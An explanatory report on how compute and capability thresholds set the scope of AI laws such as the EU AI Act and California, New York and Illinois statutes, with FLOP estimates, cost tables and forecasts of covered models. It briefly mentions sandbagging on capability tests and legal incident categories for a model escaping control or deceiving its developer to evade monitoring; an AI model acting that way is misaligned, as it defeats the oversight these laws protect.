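# Scope creep of fixed compute and capability thresholds in AI regulation

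## What is a compute or capability threshold, and how can its scope grow?

Several laws on artificial intelligence use a threshold to limit their scope to the largest or most capable models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), from a working group that advised California's governor, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares some quantity with a set value and applies more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. Such rules are common in other fields. American businesses with less than $500,000 in annual gross revenue fall below one threshold for record-keeping duties under federal labor law, and banks with $250 billion or more in assets face closer supervision by the Federal Reserve.

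AI laws usually base their thresholds on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, while California and New York use 10^26 (Rijo, *Explaining frontier model*, 2026). Lawmakers chose these numbers with a handful of "frontier" developers in mind, the companies that build the most advanced models of the day. Critics doubt that the thresholds will keep applying to so few companies. In October 2026 the investor David Sacks wrote in a post about a draft federal bill with a 10^25 threshold that "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). The question is whether rules written for a few large developers will come to cover startups, academics and businesses that only use a model, without any legislature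 having decided that they should.

### Counting the operations

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them. The developer feeds in text split into tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model predicts the next token, and the training program shifts the parameters slightly to improve the prediction. The arithmetic this takes is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step such as adding or multiplying two numbers.

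A FLOP count is a total number of operations, and is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate this total for the Nvidia A100. At its rated speed of 312 trillion operations per second, the chip performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. A developer would therefore need roughly 1,000 of these chips, running at that speed for a year, to reach 10^25 FLOP. In practice it would need more, because chips in training runs fall short of their rated speed.

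Nobody has to log every operation. For an ordinary language model, a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making the prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating the correction takes about four. This is the standard approximation, and *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies it to about a dozen open models.

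Take Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta reports the same figure in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It is nearly four times the European threshold and a little over a third of the American one. The formula also works for older systems. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, it gives 3.15 × 10^23, compared with the 3.14 × 10^23 listed in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022).

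| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | 6 × N × D | Share of 10^25 | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.15 × 10^23 | 3% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 1.7 × 10^24 | 17% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 380% | 38% |

A model's size is a poor guide to whether it exceeds a compute threshold. Qwen3-8B, a small Chinese model, has less than a twentieth of GPT-3's parameters, but its training took more than five times as much compute because its developer used 120 times as much text.

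The compute total also depends on which parameters are counted. Many recent models have a "mixture-of-experts" design, which uses only a fraction of the parameters to process each token, and N then means the number of active parameters. A model with a trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active, would take about 4.7 × 10^24 operations to train on as much text as Llama 3.1, which is below even the European threshold.

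A compute threshold's scope also depends on which stages of training count toward the total. After the main run, known as pre-training, developers refine a model with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Under an explanatory recital in the AI Act, those stages count, as does generating synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1 percent to the total. In the cases they knew of, it never added more than about 14 percent, except for one small robotics model. That argument was stronger in 2024 than it is now, because developers have since put much more computing into reinforcement learning.

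### Why lawmakers chose compute

Much of the appeal of a compute threshold is that it can be applied before training starts. Developers budget a large training run well in advance, so they can know beforehand whether it will cross the threshold, and a regulator can attach duties to the training itself, such as protecting the model from theft. Test results are available only once there is a model to test, and user numbers only after release. The California working group pointed out that a rule can hardly require good training data practices from a developer who learns only after deployment that the rule applied.

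Compute is also a plain number that can be compared across different makes of hardware. Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, so an outsider could in principle check a developer's figure without seeing the model's design. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the three jurisdictions it examines all rely on figures that developers report themselves.

Heim and Koessler estimate that renting chips for a training run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million, and for 10^26 about $70 million, excluding staff and earlier experiments. A company that can pay this much can presumably pay for compliance too, while most university laboratories can afford neither. This is the main argument that a compute threshold spares small developers, but it depends on the price of computing, which keeps falling.

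The link between compute and capability is the most important consideration, and the most disputed. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and its loss, a measure of its prediction error. Models with lower loss tend to do better at practical tasks, and more capable models can do more damage if misused. The link also makes a compute threshold hard to evade, because a developer that cuts compute without improving its methods gets a weaker model.

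But each step in this chain is only approximate. Heim and Koessler, who favor compute thresholds, still call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk. They would use a threshold only as a first filter. Crossing it would require a developer to notify the regulator and test the model, and the test results would determine most of the developer's other obligations. The California group was less enthusiastic about compute but similarly advised lawmakers not to rely on it alone.

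### Other triggers

A capability threshold is based on what a model can do. The AI Act has one at its core, aimed at models whose capabilities "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models, and uses a compute threshold as a shortcut for finding them. Capability is more closely tied than compute to the harm lawmakers fear, but it is much harder to measure. Small changes in the wording of a question can change a model's score, experts disagree about which tests to use, and no test can prove that a model lacks an ability. Developers may also make a model do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

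Lawmakers can also base a threshold on the cost of training. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered a newly trained model only if training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so the cost test was already harder to meet than the compute test, and the gap would have grown as chips got cheaper.

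A revenue floor exempts developers below a certain annual revenue from some or all duties, whatever models they train. This protects startups directly, but the California group warned against general measures of company size. Such a measure could miss a small company with a hugely influential model, such as China's DeepSeek, yet cover a large manufacturer that was only experimenting with AI.

Crossing a threshold can have different legal effects. Under President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked on returning to office, a developer that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations had to report to the government, even if it could show that the model was harmless. The AI Act instead creates a rebuttable presumption. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk, but the provider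 may present evidence that the model does not. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

A small developer can avoid some of the regulation by rebutting the presumption, but it must first notify the Commission within two weeks and then make its case, which is itself a regulatory burden.

### Four ways coverage can grow

The simplest way for a threshold's scope to grow is for more models to pass it while the number stays fixed. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys, in chips for machine learning, doubles about every 2.1 years. The compute used to train the largest models had been growing faster, about fourfold a year. At that pace, the largest model would reach a threshold set at ten times the compute of today's largest in about 20 months. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*,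 expect more than a hundred models to exceed the EU threshold by the end of 2028.

Officials can also raise or lower the number, if the law lets them. Executive Order 14110 gave that power to the Secretary of Commerce, and the AI Act gives it to the Commission. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), the 10^26 threshold is supposed to rise over time so that it affects only a few frontier systems. If officials never raise it, the law's coverage also widens, because more models exceed the threshold.

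Third, regulators or courts could read the rule to cover people who adapt someone else's model, or deployers, who build products on a model they did not train. A small company that fine-tunes Llama 3.1 405B with 1 percent of the original compute would use 3.8 × 10^23 operations, about a twenty-sixth of the European threshold. If the count includes Meta's training run, however, the company is responsible for a model at nearly four times the threshold. SB 1047 dealt with this by setting a separate threshold for fine-tuning of 3 × 10^25 operations, below which the result counted as a derivative of the original model.

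Finally, a legislature can widen a law's coverage by passing a new one. This is not scope creep, which here means growth in coverage without a new decision by the legislature. Sacks's warning combines the two. Congress itself would be choosing a threshold of 10^25, but his prediction that the bill will "eventually" cover most of Silicon Valley is about growth after that choice, which would be scope creep.

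### Covering too much and covering too little

Growth in coverage is a mistake only when it is over-inclusive, meaning that the rule covers models or developers that do not pose the risk it is meant to address. If a hundred models cross a threshold and every one of them could help an amateur attack a power grid, the rule covers many more developers than before but still works as intended.

The right response to this growth depends on its cause. Cheaper chips let more developers reach 10^25 operations but do not change what a model trained with that much compute can do. Heim and Koessler accept that a regulator might raise the threshold in response, to reduce the burden on smaller firms and its own staff, but note that this would mean accepting more risk. Better training methods make a model trained with the same compute more capable, which is a reason to lower the threshold.

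They also produce the opposite failure, under-inclusion, in which a rule misses models that pose the risk. On December 4, 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year had taken less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He concluded that a threshold of 10^26 alone could miss highly capable models, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic had been urging a threshold of 10^25 for large developers since June. Its figures already include reinforcement learning as well as pre-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, so counting both would not bring those models over 10^26.

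Other work suggests that the problem could grow. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which each increase in compute brings a smaller gain, so modest models gradually approach the performance of the largest. Developers can also improve a finished model's answers by letting it compute for longer on each question, and *Beyond Training* (2026) finds no existing regime that attaches a duty to this use of compute.

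A single compute threshold can cover a weaker model while missing a more capable one. Suppose one company uses 1.5 × 10^26 operations to train a mediocre model, while a more efficient rival trains a better one with 6 × 10^25. A threshold of 10^26 covers only the first company. Raising it to 2 × 10^26 exempts both. Lowering it to 5 × 10^25 covers both, along with every other developer that uses between 5 × 10^25 and 10^26 operations, whether or not its model is dangerous.

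## Which AI laws use thresholds, and whom do they cover today?

Four enacted laws use training compute to decide which AI models or developers they regulate: the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Congress has considered similar bills but has passed none. All three state laws cover developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, but most of their duties and all of their fines apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The AI Act has lower thresholds and no revenue floor.

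| Law | Compute trigger | Revenue floor | Main duties | Maximum fine | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 (indicative) | None | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 (rebuttable presumption) | None | As above, plus notification, testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | As above | As above |
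| California SB 53 | 10^26 | None for basic duties, $500 million for the rest | Basic: transparency report, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection. Large developers: safety framework, risk assessments | $1 million per violation, large developers only | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | As in California | Basic: transparency report, incident reports within 72 hours. Large developers: safety framework, risk assessments, registration | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation, large developers only | January 1, 2027 |
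| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | As in California | Basic: as in New York, plus whistleblower protection. Large developers: as in New York, plus a yearly outside audit | As in New York | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |

### Two thresholds in the AI Act

The AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, in two layers. The lower layer requires anyone who puts such a model on the European market to keep technical documentation, inform businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The compute figure for this layer comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), not from the Act itself. As Rijo summarizes the guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations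 and it can generate text, images or video.

A threshold of 10^23 operations is low. At the prices Heim and Koessler used in 2024, that much compute cost about $70,000, less than a year's pay for one engineer. GPT-3 used three times as much compute in 2020, and the small Qwen3-8B used about 17 times as much. Startups and university laboratories can therefore already be regulated providers in Europe, although the duties at this level are mostly paperwork. The Act also excludes models built only for scientific research, and it waives some documentation duties for open-source models that pose no systemic risk.

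The 10^23 figure is only a guide. The law firm Freshfields explains that a model above it falls outside the rules if it does one narrow job, such as transcribing speech, and that a model below it can still be covered if it is general enough. The Commission raised the figure from 10^22 in its draft guidelines to 10^23 in the final version without any change to the Act.

The upper layer begins at 10^25 operations, where the law presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission, test the model (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce the risks it could pose across the EU, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. These duties do not depend on the provider's size, so a startup that spends $7 million on computing to reach 10^25 operations has the same obligations as Google unless it rebuts the presumption.

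The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so it can take a larger share of turnover from small companies than from large ones. Every company with turnover below €500 million faces the same €15 million ceiling, which is one and a half times the annual sales of a startup with €10 million in turnover. Such a penalty is unlikely because the Commission must keep its fines proportionate.

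### Where 10^26 came from

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced the American threshold in October 2023, before any of the state laws. No model on the market had reached it at the time, according to *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an August 2026 critique of fixed thresholds by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. In Europe, by contrast, GPT-4 had already passed the threshold of 10^25 operations in March 2023, before lawmakers settled the text of the AI Act, according to estimates by the research group Epoch AI.

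Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump had revoked the executive order the month before, so as far as outsiders can tell, no developer released a model above the order's threshold while the order was in force.

State laws still use the order's threshold, although the order itself is no longer in force. California's legislators used it in the vetoed SB 1047 and again in SB 53. New York and Illinois followed, and all three state laws keep the order's phrase "integer or floating-point operations." The Center for Data Innovation sees no strong technical basis for the figure. Nobody could have based it on tests of models that size, since none were available. It was more of a forecast, a round number somewhat above the largest models of 2023 that would apply once developers built something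 bigger. At least one developer had done so by the time California enacted SB 53 in September 2025.

### What makes a developer a "frontier developer"

*California Senate Bill 53* (AGORA, 2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A weather-forecasting model would presumably not qualify, however much compute it used, because it isn't designed for general output. The operation count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes the developer makes.

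A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to train one. In California and New York, the definition also includes the compute a developer "intends to use," so a company can become a frontier developer near the start of a training run, months before the model is finished. Companies that only use, host or build products on other developers' models are not frontier developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains this exclusion for New York.

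The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* took its present form in March 2026, when the state replaced an earlier version with one close to California's law. The earlier version covered models that cost more than $100 million in computing, as well as some models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's output. Lawmakers dropped both provisions and adopted the $500 million revenue test.

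The revenue test determines which frontier developers are "large frontier developers." It counts gross revenue from the preceding calendar year, from any line of business, including the revenue of affiliates. An affiliate is any company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner. A startup with almost no sales is therefore a large frontier developer if a big technology company controls it. A supermarket chain that trained a large enough language model would also be one, because its grocery revenue counts.

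### What a startup would face above 10^26

Suppose an independent startup with $40 million in annual revenue trains a general-purpose model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The computing would cost about $84 million at Heim and Koessler's prices, so the startup would need wealthy investors. It would be a frontier developer in all three states once the New York and Illinois laws take effect, provided it offers the model there.

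The startup's most regular duty would be to publish a transparency report on its website by the time it releases each new frontier model or substantially modified version. The report must include the release date, supported languages, kinds of output, intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and a way to contact the company. Developers commonly publish most of this in a "system card," a technical description that accompanies a new model, and a system card with all the required items satisfies the law.

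It would also have to report critical safety incidents, within 15 days of discovery in California and, in New York and Illinois, within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The definition of an incident is narrow, and a small developer might never have one to report. It includes theft of the model's parameters or loss of control over the model, but only if this causes death or bodily injury. It also includes actual harm from a "catastrophic risk", a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The model must have contributed by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out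 a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. The only incident that requires no injury or damage is one in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, and it counts only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Finally, the startup could not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from its models, unless it made them reasonably and in good faith. California and Illinois would also bar it from retaliating against safety staff who report serious dangers and require it to tell those employees their rights. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

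None of the three laws would require this startup to test its model for dangerous abilities, write a safety plan or hire an auditor. They also set no fine if it ignores the duties it does have. *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, November 2026) notes that smaller frontier developers must report incidents too, but the attorney general can seek penalties under the act only from large ones. SB 53 and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) limit penalties in the same way. The startup would still have some legal exposure, because an employee in California who suffers retaliation can sue and recover attorney's fees, and all three laws leave existing legal remedies in place.

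New York's abandoned cost test would have exempted this startup, because its $84 million training run would have fallen below the $100 million floor. The amended law covers it, with light duties and no fines. In this case, the amendment widened the law's coverage, but companies like this one stand to lose little from it.

### What changes above $500 million

If the startup's revenue passed $500 million during 2028, it would become a large frontier developer on January 1, 2029. Its biggest new task would be to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework," a document that explains how it identifies and manages catastrophic risks. The framework has to set out how the company:

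- decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, and what it does if so;
- uses outside experts to assess the risks;
- protects unreleased models from theft;
- responds to critical safety incidents;
- manages risks from models it uses internally, including a model that evades oversight.

The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. Failing to follow its own framework is a violation, so a company that promises more takes on more legal obligations. Each transparency report must now summarize the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The company must also send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from its internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another agreed schedule. California and Illinois also require an anonymous channel for employees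 to report safety concerns.

New York and Illinois go further than California by requiring registration. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without filing a disclosure statement that identifies its owners and contacts. It also pays a share of the program's running costs. Failure to file can bring a penalty of $1,000 a day. In both laws, the duty to file falls on large frontier developers, but the penalty clause applies to "any person" who operates a "large frontier model," a term that neither law defines.

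Only Illinois requires an independent audit (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). From 2028, an outside firm with no financial interest in the developer must check each year whether the developer has complied with the framework and transparency rules. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. A company that has just crossed the revenue floor gets 90 days before the audit duty begins, but the statute gives it no similar period for the framework.

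The two tiers suggest that legislators were more worried about burdening small companies than about failing to cover them. In the findings at the start of SB 53, California's legislature lists the aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier." It also acknowledges that these companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time." The legislature thus expected that any large extension of the law would come through new legislation, although it also ordered an annual review of the definitions.

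The revenue floor protects academics less. New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI, along with Empire AI, a research consortium. California and Illinois have no such exemption. Many large private universities have well over $500 million in annual revenue, and one that trained a model using more than 10^26 operations would apparently face the full set of duties, though few could afford the computing.

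### Who is covered at the end of 2026

There is no official list yet of the companies the state laws cover. New York and Illinois must each publish a list of the developers that file. New York opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026, and large developers have until January 1, 2027 to file. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) points out that neither the law nor the state's announcement names a covered company. California has no registration. A year after SB 53 passed there, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues, *Trust but Verify* (2026), still listed which companies to cover among the decisions the state faced.

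Commentators mostly agree on the main companies covered. *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (張, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta as covered in New York. In *Big tech, meet big oversight*, the law firm McDonald Hopkins expects the Illinois law to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, among others. Because the definitions match, a company that qualifies in one state will generally qualify in the others if it operates there. xAI also qualifies if Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3 is right. Its own revenue hardly matters because affiliates' revenue counts too, and Musk also controls the rocket company SpaceX.

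Counting affiliates, all these companies have far more than $500 million in revenue, so their status depends on compute, which most of them do not publish. Outsiders have to estimate it from reports of how many chips a company used and for how long. For example, 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each rated at about 990 trillion operations per second, would perform about 1.03 × 10^26 operations in 30 days if they ran at 40 percent of that speed, and 7.7 × 10^25 if they ran at 30 percent. An outsider who knew the number of chips and the exact dates, but not the speed, could not tell whether this training run had crossed the American threshold.

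Published safety frameworks are also weak evidence of which companies the laws cover. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have one, but the first two adopted theirs in 2023, before any of these laws existed. Meta's position is also less clear than the news reports suggest. Llama 3.1 405B took well under 10^26 operations, so the state laws apply to Meta only if a later model exceeded that threshold. Amazon and Microsoft, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum with the other four companies, easily pass the revenue test, so whether they are covered depends on how much compute their own largest models took.

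A law can cover a company without covering most of its models. Anthropic, which has disclosed more than most companies, said in December that most of its 2026 Claude models stayed below 10^26 operations. This implies that at least one did not, which is enough to make Anthropic a large frontier developer. But the state laws require transparency reports and risk summaries only for models above the threshold.

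The group in Europe is larger. According to Rijo, Epoch AI had counted 33 publicly disclosed models from 12 developers at or above 10^25 operations as of June 2025. The count is an estimate, and some of those models may not have been on sale in the EU. Meta is the clearest case because it published a compute figure for Llama 3.1 405B. It declined to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice (PPC Land, *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*), but the Act still applies to it. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reported in November that the Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

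The lower tier of the EU rules covers more companies. The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) dates the requests to September 1 and counts more than 30 recipients. If that count is roughly right, the Commission has contacted more than twice as many companies as Epoch AI counted above 10^25.

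Any startups that cross the American threshold will be harder to identify. Only large frontier developers have to register, so the lists in New York and Illinois will omit any company below the revenue floor. The main public evidence that such a company had crossed the threshold would be the transparency report on its own website, and the company would face no fine under these laws for failing to publish one.

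## How many models and developers will cross a fixed line as computing gets cheaper?

In the spring of 2025, two groups of researchers forecast how many models would exceed the thresholds in these laws. Only one or two models were above 10^26 operations at the time, and both groups expected about 80 at some point in 2028. Both forecasts counted models, but a company can release many models, and the number of companies above each threshold has grown much more slowly.

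### Two forecasts

Kumar and Manning used data on models released from 2017 to 2023 from Epoch AI's database of notable models. A model can be notable because it advanced the state of the art, drew more than 1,000 citations, had over a million monthly users, mattered historically or cost more than $1 million to develop. They used this data to project how training compute would be distributed across each year's releases through 2028, then counted the models above each threshold. They repeated this under a range of scenarios, so the result is an interval as well as a median.

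One forecast for the end of 2028 gives a median of 165 models trained with more than 10^25 operations, with a 90 percent interval of 103 to 306. For models above 10^26, the median is 81 and the interval is 45 to 148. In the forecast, the number of models added each year also grows. A new threshold usually sits near the top of the range of training compute, where there are few models. As training runs get larger, the same threshold falls in the middle of the range, where there are many more.

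Kumar and Manning also tested a threshold that moves with the largest training run to date, covering models within a factor of ten of it. Their median forecast was 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 through 2028. That would add up to about 60 models over four years, but the number covered each year would stay roughly the same. Their other counts grow at an accelerating rate because the threshold stays fixed while training runs get larger.

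Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), published a month later, first projects the compute of each year's largest training run by multiplying the money spent on the computing cluster, the speed each dollar buys, and the length of the run. It then estimates the compute of the year's other models relative to the largest, assuming they follow the distribution of 2010 to 2024, in which a few models come close to the largest and most use far less compute. It runs the projection for three scenarios.

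| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models within a factor of ten of the largest run, 2030 | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total above 10^26, start of 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| Total above 10^26, start of 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The median scenario extends past trends, with the largest training run growing 4.6-fold a year. The count of models above 10^26 FLOP reaches 80 at the start of 2028, about a year earlier than in Kumar and Manning's median. In the conservative scenario, companies finish the clusters they were already building in 2025 and then stop increasing their investment, but the count grows sixfold between 2027 and 2030. Once a few developers can routinely train above a threshold, the total rises with every new model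 they release, even if the models stop getting larger.

The aggressive scenario is hard to believe. It would take about 700 gigawatts for training alone in 2030, but the researchers expected AI data centers to have only around 100 gigawatts for all purposes that year. The median scenario would take about 50 gigawatts for training. The researchers had already cut the investment figures in both scenarios because the first versions needed too much power.

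They also tested the method by using only data through 2022 to predict how many new models would exceed each of four high thresholds in 2024, and were off by five models on average. Using data through 2019, they were off by 8.5. Errors of that size hardly matter to a forecast of 200 models, but they matter when the true number is three or four. The test also used a simple extrapolation of training compute, so it provides little evidence about the investment scenarios. The two forecasts also confirm each other less strongly than they seem to, because both rely on the same database.

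The database probably undercounts the models a regulator would see. Epoch AI treats a base model and the versions refined from it as one model, so DeepSeek's V3 and its reasoning model R1 count once. A law that treated each version separately would cover more models. The database also often omits obscure models. In May 2025, at least 324 known models had probably taken more than 10^23 operations to train, the EU's indicative figure for general-purpose models, but only 84 of them were notable and had a compute estimate. This gap affects small developers most, since their models are the least likely to attract citations or users. It should be narrower at 10^25 operations, because a training run of that size still costs well over $1 million, which is enough to make a model notable if the public hears about it.

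### Cheaper chips and bigger budgets

More models can exceed a fixed threshold because each operation costs less or because developers spend more. The cause affects which companies cross it, since lower prices let a developer reach the threshold on the same budget as before, while larger budgets are open only to developers that can raise the money.

So far, most of the growth has come from spending. According to Epoch AI (2026), the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training them has grown 3.5-fold. Dividing one by the other leaves the part due to cheaper computing:

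5 ÷ 3.5 ≈ 1.43

A dollar therefore bought about 43 percent more training compute each year. On a logarithmic scale, which suits growth that multiplies, higher spending accounts for about 78 percent of the increase in training compute and falling prices for 22 percent.

Chip prices suggest a similar rate. Epoch AI calculated that the performance per dollar of the AI chips sold each quarter rose by an average of 49 percent a year after inflation from 2023 through 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent. Performance per dollar rose only about 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

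The time it takes for the cost of a training run to fall tenfold depends on this rate. If performance per dollar improves by a fraction g each year, then:

years = ln(10) ÷ ln(1 + g)

If the amount of compute a dollar buys grows by 30 percent a year, roughly the rate built into the 2025 forecast, a fixed budget will buy ten times as much after 8.8 years. At the estimated rate of 49 percent, this takes 5.8 years, with an interval of 4.5 to 7.5 years. A developer whose training compute grows fivefold a year, as fast as the frontier's, gets a tenfold increase in about 17 months.

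Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, cost $490 million to train. It took an estimated 5 × 10^26 operations, so at the same rate a run of 10^26 would cost about $100 million and a run of 10^25 about $10 million. Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimates were about 30 percent lower, even though chips have become cheaper since, so both sets of figures are rough. The cost per operation seems to have been similar for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and Epoch AI inferred from its test scores that it took about 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

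The table below starts from the Grok 4 prices in 2026 and lets only the price of computing change.

| Size of run | 2026 | 2030 at 30% a year | 2030 at 49% a year | 2035 at 30% a year | 2035 at 49% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | $10 million | $3.5 million | $2 million | $0.9 million | $0.3 million |
| 10^26 | $100 million | $35 million | $20 million | $9 million | $3 million |

Cheaper hardware eventually brings small developers over a fixed threshold, but it takes years. A startup that can never spend more than $2 million on a training run could reach the European threshold of 10^25 operations in 2030 if computing gets cheaper at the faster rate, or in 2032 at the slower one. It would not reach the American threshold of 10^26 until about 2036 or 2041.

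The table may overstate small developers' prospects. The 49 percent figure is based on what the main owners of chips pay for them, which for Google and Amazon is close to the cost of production. A startup that rents chips also pays the cloud company's margin. The figure is also based on the chips' rated speeds, which training runs don't reach.

Staff are another large expense, and cheaper chips don't reduce it. In a study of models such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, Epoch AI found that research staff made up 29 to 49 percent of development costs. If staff account for 40 percent and computing for the rest, a tenfold drop in the price of computing cuts the total by only 54 percent. The startup's $2 million would have to cover the training run alone.

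These prices also have little influence on the forecasts. When Epoch AI's researchers varied their assumptions one at a time, hardware efficiency made little difference to the number of models above 10^26. The total number of notable models and their split between large and small runs mattered much more. So if chips improve faster than the researchers assumed, that is not a strong reason to raise their forecast.

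### More models, mostly from the same companies

Epoch AI's 33 models above 10^25, sorted by release date, show how differently the numbers of models and developers grew.

| By | Models above 10^25 | Developers | New developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 4 | 3 | OpenAI, Inflection, Google |
| End of 2024 | about 21 | 11 | Anthropic, Zhipu, Mistral, Aramco, Meta, Nvidia, xAI, ByteDance |
| June 2025 | 33 | 12 | Huawei |

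The number of developers over the line can grow quickly for a time, as it did in 2024, when eight crossed it for the first time. But in the first half of 2025, about a dozen new models added only one new developer. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together account for 19 of the 33 models. At least one more developer, Alibaba, has crossed the line since mid-2025. Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba trained Qwen3-Max, released in September 2025, with 1.5 × 10^25 operations.

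Even if no new developers cross a fixed line, the largest ones could train many more models above it. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. Running at 40 percent of their rated speed, that many H100s would perform 10^25 operations in about four hours and 10^26 in less than two days. OpenAI could not train a model this way, because its chips are spread over many sites and also have to serve its users. But a training run of 10^25 operations now uses very little of its capacity, so it can train several such models for different purposes.

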